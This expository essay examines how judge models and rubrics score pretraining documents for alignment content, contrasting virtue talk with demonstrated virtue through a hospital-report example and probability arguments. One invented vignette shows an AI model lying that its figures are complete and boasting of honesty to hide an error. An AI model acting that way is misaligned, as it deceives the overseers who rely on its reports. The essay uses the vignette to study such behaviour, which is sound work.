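# Talk about virtue and demonstrated virtue when language models score documents for alignment content

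## How documents are scored for alignment content

Alignment content is text that developers select or write for a language model's training data because it portrays AI systems, or agents generally, behaving honestly and safely. A language model learns by predicting the next word across a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and developers have long filtered that text for problems such as spam, duplicates and bad writing. Selecting for alignment content extends this filtering to how a text depicts conduct. Nobody can read hundreds of billions of words, so developers usually prompt another language model to score or label documents. This model is commonly called a judge, and the written criteria in its prompt are called the rubric.

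### Why developers want it

Much of the web's text about AI systems portrays them badly. This includes fiction about hostile machines and technical literature on AI safety, which describes at length how a model might deceive its developers. A language model learns from this text during pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. When developers later instruct the model to act as an AI assistant, it may behave the way the text led it to expect AI systems to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this self-fulfilling misalignment in *Alignment Pretraining*. They suggest it happens through out-of-context learning, in which a model absorbs general statements during training and later applies them without anyone repeating them.

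If bad portrayals of AI create bad expectations, as the hypothesis holds, good portrayals should improve them. Tice and colleagues report that models chose misaligned actions much less often after pretraining on extra documents about well-behaved AI. They generated the documents themselves, producing nearly 15 million texts about AI systems in difficult situations, including news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction. They specified in advance whether the AI in each text would take the aligned or the misaligned action, and asked for its reasons for avoiding the alternative. A developer who wants to find such documents in an existing corpus, or to check what a generator has actually produced, can't be sure in advance which action the AI takes and so needs a way to score the documents.

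### From rubric to filtered corpus

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) created the template for this kind of scoring in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They wanted to select educational web pages, a goal unrelated to safety. Many later pipelines have used the resulting collection, FineWeb-Edu, as a model.

Scoring begins with a rubric, which in this case is additive. A page earns one point for basic information relevant to educational topics, even with advertising mixed in, another for touching on "certain elements pertinent to education", a third for introducing concepts from school curricula, and so on, up to a fifth point for text of outstanding educational value. A judge, here a Llama 3 model, applies the rubric to a sample of pages. For each page, it writes a justification of up to 100 words, then gives the total score in a fixed format that a program can extract.

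Running a large judge over an entire corpus costs too much for most developers. *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, a blog post written as a course project, disputes this and puts the price for a model like GPT-3 at about 4.3 per cent of the training cost. The usual solution is to train a much smaller model to imitate the judge. For FineWeb-Edu, this is a 110-million-parameter encoder, a network that turns text into numbers, with a single output trained to match the judge's score from 0 to 5. Developers run this distilled classifier over every document. They then either keep only the documents that score above a threshold, commonly 3 or 4, or use the scores to decide which documents appear more often or later in training.

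The classifier accepts at most 512 tokens, a few hundred words, and this limit matters more for scoring conduct than for scoring educational content. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) describes the common workaround of cutting a long document into chunks, scoring each one and averaging the results. Every chunk of a page about photosynthesis is educational. But if a clerk in a story has reason to lie at the beginning and owns up at the end, there may be no single chunk that contains both the temptation and the choice. The sentence "the clerk was honest" fits into any chunk.

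The classifier also learns the judge's mistakes. For *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The mean FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two similar Nvidia classifiers rose more. At a threshold of 3, between 5 and a little over 7 per cent of the documents went from rejection to acceptance, depending on the classifier. They also had people apply the original rubric to 100 documents, with three annotators for each, and the human scores averaged 0.77 points below the judge's. These were the documents whose scores had changed most under rewriting, so the gap is weak evidence about ordinary pages, but it does indicate that a good part of the problem is in the labels and not only in the small model trained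 on them.

Later pipelines have made fairly small changes to the template. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) keeps the original prompt and adds only information about the language. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), on a compact model for Hindi, replaces the additive points with a single grade from 1 to 5. The rubric in *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (2025) gives separate points for coherent structure and readability, so a page's educational score now depends partly on how well it is laid out. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) describes three GPT-4o scores, each from 0 to 5, for educational value, science and technology, and toxicity.

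As that last case shows, developers can adapt the method to a new property by changing only the prompt. However, no step checks whether the judge's score tracks the property the developer had in mind.

### What the safety rubrics measure

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) scores web pages for safety instead of educational value. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini score the same subset of pages used to train the FineWeb-Edu classifier, on a scale from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), with a short reason for each score. The judge assigns the highest level that applies rather than adding up points. To score at scale, they ran a 7-billion-parameter language model with the same prompt and a small classifier trained on the labels, and took the higher of the two scores because they preferred false alarms to missed harm.

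The rubric describes its levels under headings such as language, themes, references, advice and suitability. Some criteria concern topic. A text at level 0 has "No adult themes, violence, or references to illegal activities", while level 3 includes "Brief mentions of weaponry, self-harm, or crimes without detailed descriptions". Other criteria concern tone, from respectful language at level 0 through mild profanity at level 1 to slurs at level 4, or audience, such as suitability for children. Criteria resembling conduct appear only near the top of the scale, where a text encourages violence, promotes illegal acts or discloses private information, and they concern what the text does to its readers or third parties. The rubric has no separate heading for how the people or machines in a text behave.

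Read literally, the rubric assigns level 3, "moderately unsafe", to a story in which an accountant discovers a fraud, turns down a bribe and reports the matter, because the story mentions a crime. A leaflet of pleasantries gets a 0. This is tolerable for Maini and colleagues' purpose, which was to catch harmful text. Instead of simply discarding that text, they had a model rewrite it with explanations of the risks, and they turned the worst of it into dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and says why. The scoring becomes a problem only if someone takes a score of 0 as a sign that the text portrays safe conduct.

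Some of the judges they tried and rejected could not even identify a document's topic. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave a 4 to a jokey article about motorised sunglasses, apparently because the writer had called the sun a glowing ball that sends out radiation. Its stated reason was "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". A small Qwen model gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for "illegal activity". Both models are weak by present standards, and a stronger judge would presumably not make the same errors. In the sunglasses case at least, the judge seems to have reacted to alarming words without regard to how the passage used them.

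*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) addresses this difficulty with the most careful rubric of the group. It sorts pages into Safe, Topical and Toxic, where Topical covers text that discusses a harm and Toxic covers text that promotes it. In the category of hate and violence, for instance, "Neutral documentation of extremist activities" is Topical and "explicit endorsement of terrorism" is Toxic. Classifying text by the author's stance is an improvement on classifying it by topic, but stance still differs from conduct, since a writer can endorse honesty at length without depicting an honest act.

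Even when a rubric explicitly separates talk about a thing from the thing itself, the judge may confuse the two, and a classifier trained on its labels may learn the same error. Mendu and colleagues tested a GPT-4o prompt on 491 pages that two experts had labelled by hand. It found Toxic pages with a precision of 0.87 (the share of flagged pages that were toxic) and a recall of 0.79 (the share of toxic pages that it flagged). For hate and violence, precision fell to 0.73 and recall to 0.61, which Mendu and colleagues attribute to pages that report a hateful statement or a violent incident without defending it. They then trained a small classifier, HarmFormer, on about 253,000 documents labelled with this prompt, and most of its false positives were also reporting pages.

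In some cases topic is the right thing to score. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This information is itself hazardous, and the author's attitude toward it makes little difference. On synthetic examples, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.96, against 0.94 for a small fine-tuned classifier. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they tried using it to check the documents the small classifier had flagged. Models pretrained on the doubly checked data had slightly more knowledge of these weapons than models trained on unfiltered data, whereas filtering with the small classifier alone reduced that knowledge. Chen and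 colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A judge that does well on synthetic examples may therefore do worse on the real documents it is meant to sort.

The same post proposes that developers extend filtering to misalignment by removing research papers that describe effective strategies for scheming or sabotage, and documents that encourage such behaviour. Much like the earlier pair, these criteria concern a document's topic (what it describes) and its stance (what it encourages).

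Only *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up* words its criterion in terms of conduct. A judge gives each text a score from 0 to 100 for the likelihood that it "exhibits" some behaviour the developer wants to avoid, such as deception or power-seeking. The developer then deletes texts that score above one threshold and has a model revise those above a lower one. The word "exhibits" is ambiguous, because a text may exhibit deception by misleading its reader, as a fraudulent advertisement does, or by depicting someone who misleads others, as a court report on the fraud does. The post's own example, the "deceptiveness" of a passage, does not settle which of these the judge should look for. Its author trained no model on the results, so the ambiguity has had no measurable consequences.

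All of these pipelines check documents for harm, so a document gets a good score if the judge finds nothing harmful, even if nobody in it behaves well.

### Distance from a target in value space

A proposal of September 2026 does look for something positive. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, describe the values of language models with the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which distinguishes ten basic human values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. A value profile is then a list of ten numbers, or a point in a ten-dimensional space. To place a model in this space, they put 242 questions from the World Values Survey to it and compute

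v = Σ_q w_q ⊙ Σ_a P(a | q) · φ(a)

where P(a | q) is the probability that the model gives answer a to question q, φ converts a point on the answer scale into ten numbers, and w_q records with +1, −1 or 0 whether the question counts for, against or not at all towards each value (⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry).

When prompts and fine-tuning fail to move a model towards the desired profile, Zhang and colleagues recommend further pretraining on selected documents. The developer scores each candidate document x by its distance from the target point, keeps those within a radius ε (‖v(x) − v_target‖ ≤ ε), and reduces the share of documents that would move the model away from the target.

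It is not clear what v(x) is for a document. Zhang and colleagues say that the function φ supplies it, but φ takes answers on a survey scale, and a news story or a novel comes with no such answers. Someone would have to supply them, perhaps by having a judge answer the 242 questions as the text's author would. Closeness would then measure the outlook that a text expresses. An essay praising benevolence would be easy to place near a benevolent target. Placing a plain account of a nurse who stays three hours past her shift with a frightened patient would take a good deal of inference, and a swindler's memoir full of warm sentiments might land nearer the target than the account of the nurse.

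The ten values also leave out honesty. Because the score is a single distance, it doesn't show which value a document misses on, and a document with too little benevolence can receive the same score as one with too much hedonism. The link between questions and values also depends on language models. Five models tagged each survey item, and a majority vote settled disagreements. For an item on the importance of friends in one's life, all five chose stimulation and conformity, and Zhang and colleagues treat this unanimity as a mark of high confidence. Most readers would surely have thought first of benevolence, which the paper defines by the welfare of close others, so agreement among the models doesn't show that they chose the right values.

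The paper reports how far prompts, step-by-step reasoning and two kinds of fine-tuning shifted each value in two models. It assigns one of the twenty combinations of model and value to further pretraining, but only by default, because all the less intensive methods had failed. It gives no figure for what pretraining on documents chosen by distance would achieve, so the proposal remains preliminary.

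### Keyword filters

Judges look better when compared with the keyword filters they replace. A keyword filter flags documents that contain certain terms, so it detects topic. Tice and colleagues used one to remove discussion of AI from their training data. It combined a list of terms for general writing about AI with a second list for intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000, that appear with negative sentiment, and it flagged 9.30 per cent of the pretraining data. This was adequate for comparing models trained on discussion of AI with models trained on data that mostly lacked it. But the general list flags a story about a trustworthy AI as readily as one about a treacherous AI. Chen and colleagues tried a cruder version that measures the density of dangerous names in a text, and found that it did not consistently improve their classifier. Mendu and colleagues give the standard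 objection that an article on suicide prevention contains the same words as the material it is meant to counteract.

Developers turned to judges because a language model can take account of context, which a word list cannot. A given judge may not do so, however, when it scores documents for honest or safe conduct. Suppose a developer wants documents that portray honest AI, and writes a rubric that awards 0 to 5 points for how strongly a text "reflects honesty in AI systems". One candidate is a company brochure that calls the firm's stock-keeping assistant honest, transparent and committed to the truth, but describes nothing it has done. The other is a warehouse log in which the assistant has miscounted a shipment and nobody has noticed. The assistant has reason to expect that the manager will switch it off if he finds out, but it tells him anyway. The log never uses the word "honest". If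 the judge gives the brochure a 5 and the log a 2, the developer trains the classifier on those scores, keeps the brochure and similar pages, and drops the log.

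## Mentioning, claiming and showing a virtue

The brochure described an assistant as honest, while the warehouse log recorded an assistant doing something honest. A judge that gives the brochure the higher score has mistaken the name of a virtue for the virtue itself. Philosophers of language warn against a narrower form of this confusion, and economists have worked out when a listener has reason to believe what people claim about themselves. Neither group was writing about training data, so some of their results need adjusting before they apply to documents.

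### Five texts about one error

Suppose an AI system compiles a hospital's monthly report on infections. After sending the March report, it finds that it left out Ward 6, which makes the infection rate look lower than it was. A developer might collect five short texts on this subject:

- An essay: "A system that reports figures to people who cannot check them owes them honesty, above all about its own mistakes."
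- A press release: "Our reporting assistant is honest to the core. Hospitals rely on it because it puts the truth first."
- A boast: "The director asked whether the March figures were complete. The assistant had found the missing ward an hour before. 'They are complete,' it wrote. 'I am always honest.'"
- A disclosure: "The assistant found the missing ward an hour before the director was to decide whether to renew its contract. Nobody else had noticed. It wrote to her: 'The March rate is wrong. I left out Ward 6. It should be 4.1 per cent, not 2.9.' She gave the work back to the clerks."
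- An explained disclosure: the same text, with two more sentences in the assistant's message. "I could have put this right quietly in April. But you are setting the night staffing from this figure, and if it is too low, patients will go without a nurse."

The essay is a mention, because it discusses a virtue without attributing it to anyone. The press release is an assertion, because its author states that some agent has the virtue. The boast is self-description, because the agent makes that claim about itself. All three are virtue talk. The disclosure is a demonstration, because it shows an agent acting on a virtue when acting otherwise was possible and tempting. If it also gives the agent's reasons, it is explained conduct. A talk-only document contains virtue talk but no demonstration. The boast is talk-only even though it depicts conduct, because that conduct is dishonest. Neither version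 of the disclosure contains the word "honest" or a synonym.

### Applying a word and having the property

Philosophers distinguish using an expression from mentioning it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005), "Jim went to Paris" uses the name to talk about a man, while "'Jim' has three letters" mentions it to talk about the name itself. Philosophers still disagree about how to define the distinction exactly, and punctuation doesn't reliably show whether a writer is using a word or mentioning it. John Stuart Mill wrote "Virtuous, for example, is the name of a class", a case cited in Simon Fraser University's *use and mention*, with no marks around the word he was talking about. A writer can also use and mention the same words at once. In "The auditors found that the assistant had been 'fully transparent'", the quoted words both report what the auditors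 wrote and describe the assistant. A program that relied on quotation marks to separate mention from use would misread both sentences. Experiments are needed to find out whether a language model does better.

However, the distinction doesn't go far enough for the five texts, because it concerns words. The essayist uses "honesty" in the ordinary way, to talk about honesty, and the press office uses "honest" in the ordinary way too, so neither mentions a word in the philosophers' sense. A mention as defined above is broader, because it concerns a topic. The press release and the disclosure differ in whether anything they describe is honest.

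The American philosopher Nelson Goodman described this difference in *Languages of Art* (1968). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) explains that he distinguished two ways of referring, denotation and exemplification. The label "blue" denotes blue things and needn't be blue itself. A tailor's swatch of blue cloth exemplifies blue because it is blue and the tailor uses it to refer to the colour, a combination Goodman called "possession plus reference". Shottenkirk (2009), in *Goodman's Metaphorical Exemplification*, quotes his remark that something can fall short of this by having a property without symbolising it, or by symbolising it without having it. The press release falls short in the second way.

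Goodman's co-author Catherine Elgin develops the idea in *Making Manifest* (2011). She points out that seersucker can't serve as a sample of herringbone tweed because it isn't herringbone tweed. Sewing on a label that reads "herringbone" wouldn't help. She also argues that an exemplified property needs no verbal label, since a choreographer can demonstrate a movement too fine-grained for her to describe. In the same way, the disclosure can exemplify honesty without using the word. Elgin later discusses the Judson Dance Theater, a 1960s company whose dancers walked, climbed and carried loads on stage. In her account, they exemplified features of walking by walking.

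A thing can have a property without being a sample of it. A swatch is usually square and frayed at the edges, but no customer takes it for a sample of squareness. The disclosure is honest, but it is also short, contains two percentages and concerns a hospital, so something has to make its honesty stand out. Elgin's account of laboratory experiments suggests how this might work. To find out whether a chemical causes cancer, scientists take genetically identical mice, expose half of them to it and keep all other conditions the same, so that as far as anyone can tell no other difference explains the result. Some details in the disclosure serve a similar purpose. Nobody else had noticed the missing ward, so fear of being caught is a poor explanation of the message. The assistant stood to lose its contract, so self-interest is a poor explanation too. Elgin calls a well-chosen sample of this kind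 a "telling instance".

A reader could still take the disclosure for a sample of pedantry about decimals. In the explained version, the assistant describes what it was weighing, which leaves fewer ways to read the disclosure. Similarly, Elgin's naturalist points out the colour and shape of a poison ivy plant's leaves so that his companions can recognise the next one. This is a good reason to count some talk in a document's favour, provided it accompanies an act. Whether reasons also help a model in training is an empirical question.

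Philosophers have criticized Goodman's formula. If the assistant in the disclosure also truthfully said "I am honest," it would possess honesty and refer to it, but the remark wouldn't be a sample of honesty in the way the disclosure is. The two conditions therefore don't seem to be jointly sufficient. *Five Ways of (not) Defining Exemplification* proposes reading "refers to" as the special kind of reference that samples have, and leaving it undefined. Textor (2008) finds several flaws in the account and bases a new one on Paul Grice's work on communication. At least the first proposal keeps possession as a necessary condition, which the press release doesn't meet.

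### A disposition and a single act

Honesty is harder to show with a sample than a colour is, because no single act settles whether an agent is honest. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Aristotle held that virtue is a disposition to act and feel in certain ways, and that individual actions are not themselves the virtue. He called such a state a *hexis*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle*, he distinguished it from passive conditions such as heat or sickness by its durability.

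Acts matter in this picture because they form the disposition. Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that states of character "arise out of like activities", and that the purpose of his inquiry was to become good and not merely to know what virtue is. He was describing people who repeatedly do just or brave things themselves. A model that reads about an honest assistant hasn't done anything honest, so reading the disclosure doesn't count as practice in his sense, and the passage can't settle whether the disclosure would teach the model more than the essay.

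Aristotle also set conditions on the act. George Mason University's *Notes on Nicomachean Ethics Book II* explains two of them. The agent must choose the act for its own sake, and the act must come from a firm character. People who do something brave only to impress others, and wouldn't do it unobserved, are not courageous. By this standard the disclosure proves less than it seems to, because the assistant may have suspected that the director had planted the error to test it, or may have disclosed it on a whim. The reasons in the explained version bear on the first condition, since they concern patients and not the assistant's reputation. But an agent can invent its reasons, so they are partly another claim about itself. One episode also can't show that the assistant's character is firm, as the second condition requires.

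So a demonstration is evidence of a virtue, and some evidence is stronger than other evidence.

### Why cost matters

Economists call talk cheap when it doesn't directly affect anyone's payoffs. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use an example to explain when it can still be informative. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, while the Rayco Corporation initially considers both equally likely. Rayco gains 1 if it gives a high-ability Sally a demanding job, 3 if it gives a low-ability Sally an undemanding one, and nothing from a mismatch. If Sally also does best in the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie about her ability, so Rayco can believe her.

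Farrell and Rabin then change one number, so that a low-ability Sally would get 2 from the demanding job and 1 from the undemanding one. Sally will therefore claim high ability whether or not she has it, and Rayco learns nothing from the claim. More generally, Wolitzky (2024) states in *Lecture 4* that talk is uninformative in every equilibrium if the speaker always wants the same response from the listener. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own.

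Claims of honesty resemble the second case. A dishonest assistant benefits at least as much from a reputation for honesty as an honest one does, and both can easily claim to be honest.

Bayes's rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move a reader:

odds of honesty after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | honest) / P(evidence | dishonest)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often honest agents produce the evidence with how often dishonest agents do. The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose half of all assistants are honest, and 80 per cent of both the honest and the dishonest ones say they are honest. The ratio is 0.80/0.80 = 1, so the claim leaves a reader's estimate of honesty at 50 per cent. If honest assistants disclose a damaging error 50 per cent of the time and dishonest ones 5 per cent, the ratio is 0.50/0.05 = 10. A disclosure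 then moves the reader from even odds to 10 to 1, a probability of 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

The ratio is high because dishonest assistants rarely disclose an error when disclosure has serious consequences. If the error were trivial and the hospital welcomed corrections, perhaps 95 per cent of honest assistants and 90 per cent of dishonest ones would report it. The ratio would then be about 1.06, which would raise the reader's estimate that the assistant is honest from 50 to 51 per cent. Serious consequences make both kinds disclose less often, but they deter the dishonest ones far more. Economists use the same reasoning for costly signals, such as a course of education that an able worker takes because a less able one wouldn't be willing to do the same. Good conduct that requires no sacrifice is almost as weak as a slogan as evidence of character, so a demonstration, as defined above,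 requires a temptation to act otherwise.

The size of the ratio can change Rayco's decision. With the payoffs given, the demanding job is the better offer only if the probability p that Sally has high ability satisfies p × 1 > (1 − p) × 3, which means p must be above 75 per cent. Rayco's estimate of p stays at 50 per cent after a claim with a ratio of 1, so Sally gets the undemanding job, but it rises to 91 per cent after a signal with a ratio of 10, and she gets the demanding one.

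A single disclosure may not be enough when honest assistants are rare. If only one in ten is honest, the same ratio of 10 raises the probability of honesty to just 53 per cent. A second disclosure, if independent of the first, multiplies the odds by ten again. Starting from even odds, two disclosures give about 99 per cent, which partly meets Aristotle's demand for a firm character. Silence is also evidence, though weaker. Half of the honest assistants and 95 per cent of the dishonest ones say nothing about the costly error, so the probability that an assistant is honest falls from 50 to about 34 per cent if it is known to have kept quiet about one.

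Farrell and Rabin reject the view that nobody should ever believe cheap talk. If an assistant and a user both want a good translation, the assistant is in Sally's first position when it says that it translates French better than Portuguese, and the user has reason to believe it. When interests partly conflict, vague claims can still be somewhat informative. Farrell and Rabin also concede that people lie less than game theory predicts. Perhaps, then, only 70 per cent of dishonest assistants claim to be honest, against 80 per cent of honest ones, and the claim raises the reader's estimate that the assistant is honest from 50 to 53 per cent. For the claim to be as informative as the costly disclosure, only 8 per cent of dishonest assistants could make it, which is hard to reconcile with their being dishonest.

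### If everything in a document is words

The argument so far treats the disclosure as an act. A sceptic can reply that a document contains only a narrator's assertions that acts took place, and that an author can write "it told her about the ward" as easily as "it is honest". The literary theorist Gérard Genette held a similar view. *Telling vs. Showing*, in the Living Handbook of Narratology, quotes his view that words can imitate only words, and that everything else in a narrative is a matter of "degrees of diegesis", or telling.

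The sceptic is right that both sentences come from a narrator, but they differ in content. In the handbook's standard example, "John was angry with his wife" names John's state. In a second version, John contracts his lips, clenches his fists, bangs the door and leaves the house, and the reader has to infer that he is angry. A narrator asserts both versions, but only a reader of the second learns what John did. Likewise, the press release is compatible with almost anything the assistant might have done about Ward 6. It could even be about the assistant in the boast, whereas the disclosure couldn't, because the disclosure and the boast describe incompatible conduct.

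Even so, "telling" and "showing" are poor names for the difference, because literary theorists use them for too many things. The handbook lists seven senses, including the absence of a narrator, the presence of dialogue, the speed of the narration and the reader's impression of witnessing the events. The novelist Ford Madox Ford gave "The wicked Mr. Blank shot nice Blanche's dear cat!" as an example of telling. His example of showing describes a rifle, a treetop and something scarlet and black that drops from branch to branch. The first version reports a cruel act, so a judge that scores conduct should count it, even if the sentence may be bad fiction. Köppe (2014), in *On the very idea of the telling vs. showing distinction*, tries to unify the accounts around a particular type of imagining by the reader. That may suit novels, but a terse incident log can record an honest act that required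 sacrifice while leaving the reader little to imagine.

Only one of the handbook's senses is close to what a developer needs: whether an author states a character's traits or leaves readers to infer them. This distinction also has to be loosened, because an author can do both. The critic Wayne Booth objected to clear-cut versions of it and was more interested in how authors combine comment with showing. If the narrator of the disclosure added "It was an honest thing to do", the text would still be a demonstration. A sentence such as "The assistant always reports its own errors" is harder to place, but it belongs with the assertions because it describes a type of act without giving an occasion on which the assistant was tempted and made a choice.

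The sceptic's point does expose an ambiguity in the phrase "an honest document". It may mean that the topic is honesty, that a depicted agent behaves honestly, or that the text itself is accurate and candid. A document can be honest in one of these senses but not another. If the events in the boast really happened and a newspaper printed the passage, the text would be honest even though its main character was not. If the manufacturer invented the disclosure to sell its product, the text would be dishonest, although the assistant it depicts is honest. In Goodman's terms, the disclosure is linked to honesty by a chain of reference. Its words needn't be honest themselves, just as the word "blue" needn't be blue, because they denote an act and the act exemplifies honesty.

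The likelihood ratio supports different conclusions about an assistant in a story and a real one. Within the story, the reader takes the events as given and can infer that an assistant that discloses something against its own interests is probably honest. For a real assistant, the reader also has to allow for invention, because the disclosure harms the assistant in the story and not whoever wrote it. Using the earlier figures, suppose that a fifth of the dishonest assistants that kept quiet have manufacturers who publish an invented disclosure anyway, that every real disclosure is published, and that nobody invents one for an honest assistant. Then 24 per cent of dishonest assistants have a disclosure story (5 per cent plus a fifth of the other 95). The ratio falls from 10 to about 2, and the probability of honesty falls from 91 to 68 per cent.

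A hospital deciding whether to buy the assistant should care about this. A developer who wants text that depicts good conduct has less reason to care and can use an openly fictional disclosure, but can't treat it as a record of how any existing system behaves.

### When speech is the conduct

Genette made an exception for speech, which matters for AI systems because they act largely by producing text. When a narrator quotes the message "I left out Ward 6", the reader sees the assistant's act itself, not just a description of it. The same is true of a quoted warning or refusal. A judge that looked only for physical deeds would miss most of the demonstrations an AI system could give.

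One way to tell speech that shows a virtue from speech that only talks about it is to remove a sentence and ask what the agent would then have failed to do. If the assistant had opened its message with "I am always honest," the director would be just as well informed without those words. Without "I left out Ward 6", she would know that the rate had changed but not what the assistant had done wrong. Similarly, an assistant that tells an engineer "I always put safety first" still hasn't warned him that a valve will fail under load.

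Whether a statement demonstrates a virtue also depends on the events around it. "I won't backdate this certificate" is a refusal if someone has asked for a false date and the assistant then leaves the certificate alone. If the assistant backdates it anyway, the sentence was only talk, and if nobody asked for a false date, there was nothing to refuse. "I will tell the director tomorrow" is a promise, and it shouldn't count as a disclosure until the speaker tells the director.

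Self-description can also be conduct. In the boast, "I am always honest" is a lie that discourages the director from asking more questions, so the most explicit claim of virtue in the five texts is part of the worst behaviour in them. An assistant that says "I sometimes hide my mistakes" claims no virtue, but if the statement is true and puts the assistant's contract at risk, it is a confession. Such an admission is easier to believe than a boast. In the second version of Sally's story, a high-ability Sally gets 2 from the demanding job and nothing from the other, so she has no reason to understate her ability. Rayco could therefore believe Sally if she said that her ability was low.

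## How a small scoring error changes the selected data

Overrating one brochure that talks about virtue does little damage. But if a corpus contains many more of these brochures than warehouse logs that demonstrate virtue, the same error can fill most of the selected data with virtue talk, even when the judge scores the logs higher on average.

### Rare demonstrations and common talk

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has one million documents, of which 10,000 are demonstrations, 50,000 are talk-only and 940,000 are neither. At the original threshold, the judge passes 80 per cent of the demonstrations, 40 per cent of the talk-only documents and 0.1 per cent of the rest. The table compares the result with two alternatives. One is a stricter threshold, at which the judge passes 20 per cent of the demonstrations, 15 per cent of the talk-only documents and none of the rest.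 The other is a better judge that passes only 10 per cent of the talk-only documents at the original threshold.

| | Corpus | Original threshold | Stricter threshold | Better judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Talk-only | 50,000 | 20,000 | 7,500 | 5,000 |
| Neither | 940,000 | 940 | 0 | 940 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 28,940 | 9,500 | 13,940 |
| Share of demonstrations | 1% | 27.6% | 21.1% | 57.4% |

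At the original threshold, a demonstration is twice as likely to pass as a talk-only document. But talk-only documents outnumber demonstrations five to one in the corpus, so they still outnumber them five to two after filtering. Even if the judge recognised every demonstration, their share of the selected documents would rise only to 32.3 per cent, because the 20,000 talk-only documents would still pass.

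A developer could easily miss this problem when testing the judge. On a test set with equal numbers of demonstrations and talk-only documents, two thirds of the documents that pass would be demonstrations. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) explains that this share, called precision, depends on how common the positive cases are. It recommends judging a classifier by its sensitivity (the share of positives it passes) and specificity (the share of negatives it rejects), which don't depend on that ratio. But the judge in the example also looks excellent on these measures, with a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 97.9 per cent, which average about 89 per cent. Its specificity is high because nearly all the negatives are documents about neither conduct nor virtue, which are easy to reject. To see the problem, the developer would have to measure the pass rate for talk-only documents separately.

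The real rates are unknown here, and people would have to label a sample by hand to measure them. If demonstrations make up 1 per cent of the corpus, a random sample of 1,000 documents would contain only about ten of them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to correct a judge's raw pass rate with its measured sensitivity and specificity. In the example, this recovers the true figure of 1 per cent. But the correction only works if the mix of negatives stays the same. If the developer moved to a corpus with 100,000 talk-only documents and reused the old specificity, the corrected estimate would be 3.6 per cent, although demonstrations still made up 1 per cent.

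### Why a stricter threshold can backfire

A developer who finds too many brochures in the selected data may well raise the threshold. In the example, this lowers the share of demonstrations from 27.6 to 21.1 per cent and discards 6,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations that had passed.

This can happen when overt wording gets top marks more reliably than subtle conduct. A brochure that repeats the rubric's words may get a 5, while a passing mention of honesty gets a 1, so talk-only scores spread widely. A judge has to infer the honesty in the warehouse log from what happens in it, and might give most such documents a 3 or a 4. If scores within each group follow a normal distribution, the invented pass rates imply that talk-only scores are a little over twice as spread out as demonstration scores. Talk-only documents then outnumber demonstrations at the very top, even though their average score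 is lower.

*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) describes a related effect in choosing among candidates. When a selector takes fewer than half of them, the group whose quality estimates vary less is under-represented, even if the estimates are right on average.

A stricter threshold doesn't always make the selection worse. If both groups' scores had the same spread, a threshold that passed 20 per cent of demonstrations would pass only about 2.6 per cent of talk-only documents, and demonstrations would make up about 60 per cent of the selected documents. A developer therefore needs to know how the two groups' scores are distributed near the threshold before raising it.

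### A linear model of selection

So far, each document has belonged to one of three groups. In practice, a document may show a good deal of conduct and also talk about it. A simple model gives each document an amount of demonstration D and an amount of virtue talk M, and treats the judge's score as

score = D + bM + noise

where b is the weight the judge gives to talk. The developer keeps the documents with the highest scores.

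Price's equation, from evolutionary biology, describes how such selection changes an average. Gardner (2020) explains in *Price's equation made clear* that the change has two parts: the covariance between a trait and fitness, and any change in the trait between parents and offspring. Gardner notes that the equation also holds outside biology. For a filter, a document's fitness is its weight in the selected data, which is zero if the developer drops the document. Filtering doesn't alter the documents, so only the covariance remains.

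If D, M and the noise are normal variables, the average of each quantity shifts in proportion to its covariance with the score. For independent variables, cov(D, score) = var(D) and cov(M, score) = b·var(M), so

(shift in M) / (shift in D) = b·var(M) / var(D)

Suppose the judge gives talk half the weight of conduct (b = 0.5), and talk has twice the standard deviation of conduct, or four times the variance. The ratio is then 0.5 × 4 = 2, so talk rises two units for each unit that conduct rises. Neither the noise nor a stricter threshold changes this ratio, though the noise makes both shifts smaller. The stricter threshold backfires in the earlier example because distinct groups have unequal spreads, and this model has no such groups.

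Talk and conduct may also be correlated. The correlation is positive if stories about honesty tend both to show it and to name it, and negative if brochures describe no events and logs contain no praise. The covariances then become

cov(D, score) = var(D) + b·cov(D, M)

cov(M, score) = b·var(M) + cov(D, M)

The next table, also with invented numbers, shows what happens when the developer keeps the top 10 per cent. The standard deviations are 1 for conduct, 2 for talk and 1 for noise.

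| Weight on talk (b) | Correlation of D and M | Change in average D | Change in average M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1.24 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1.01 | +2.03 |
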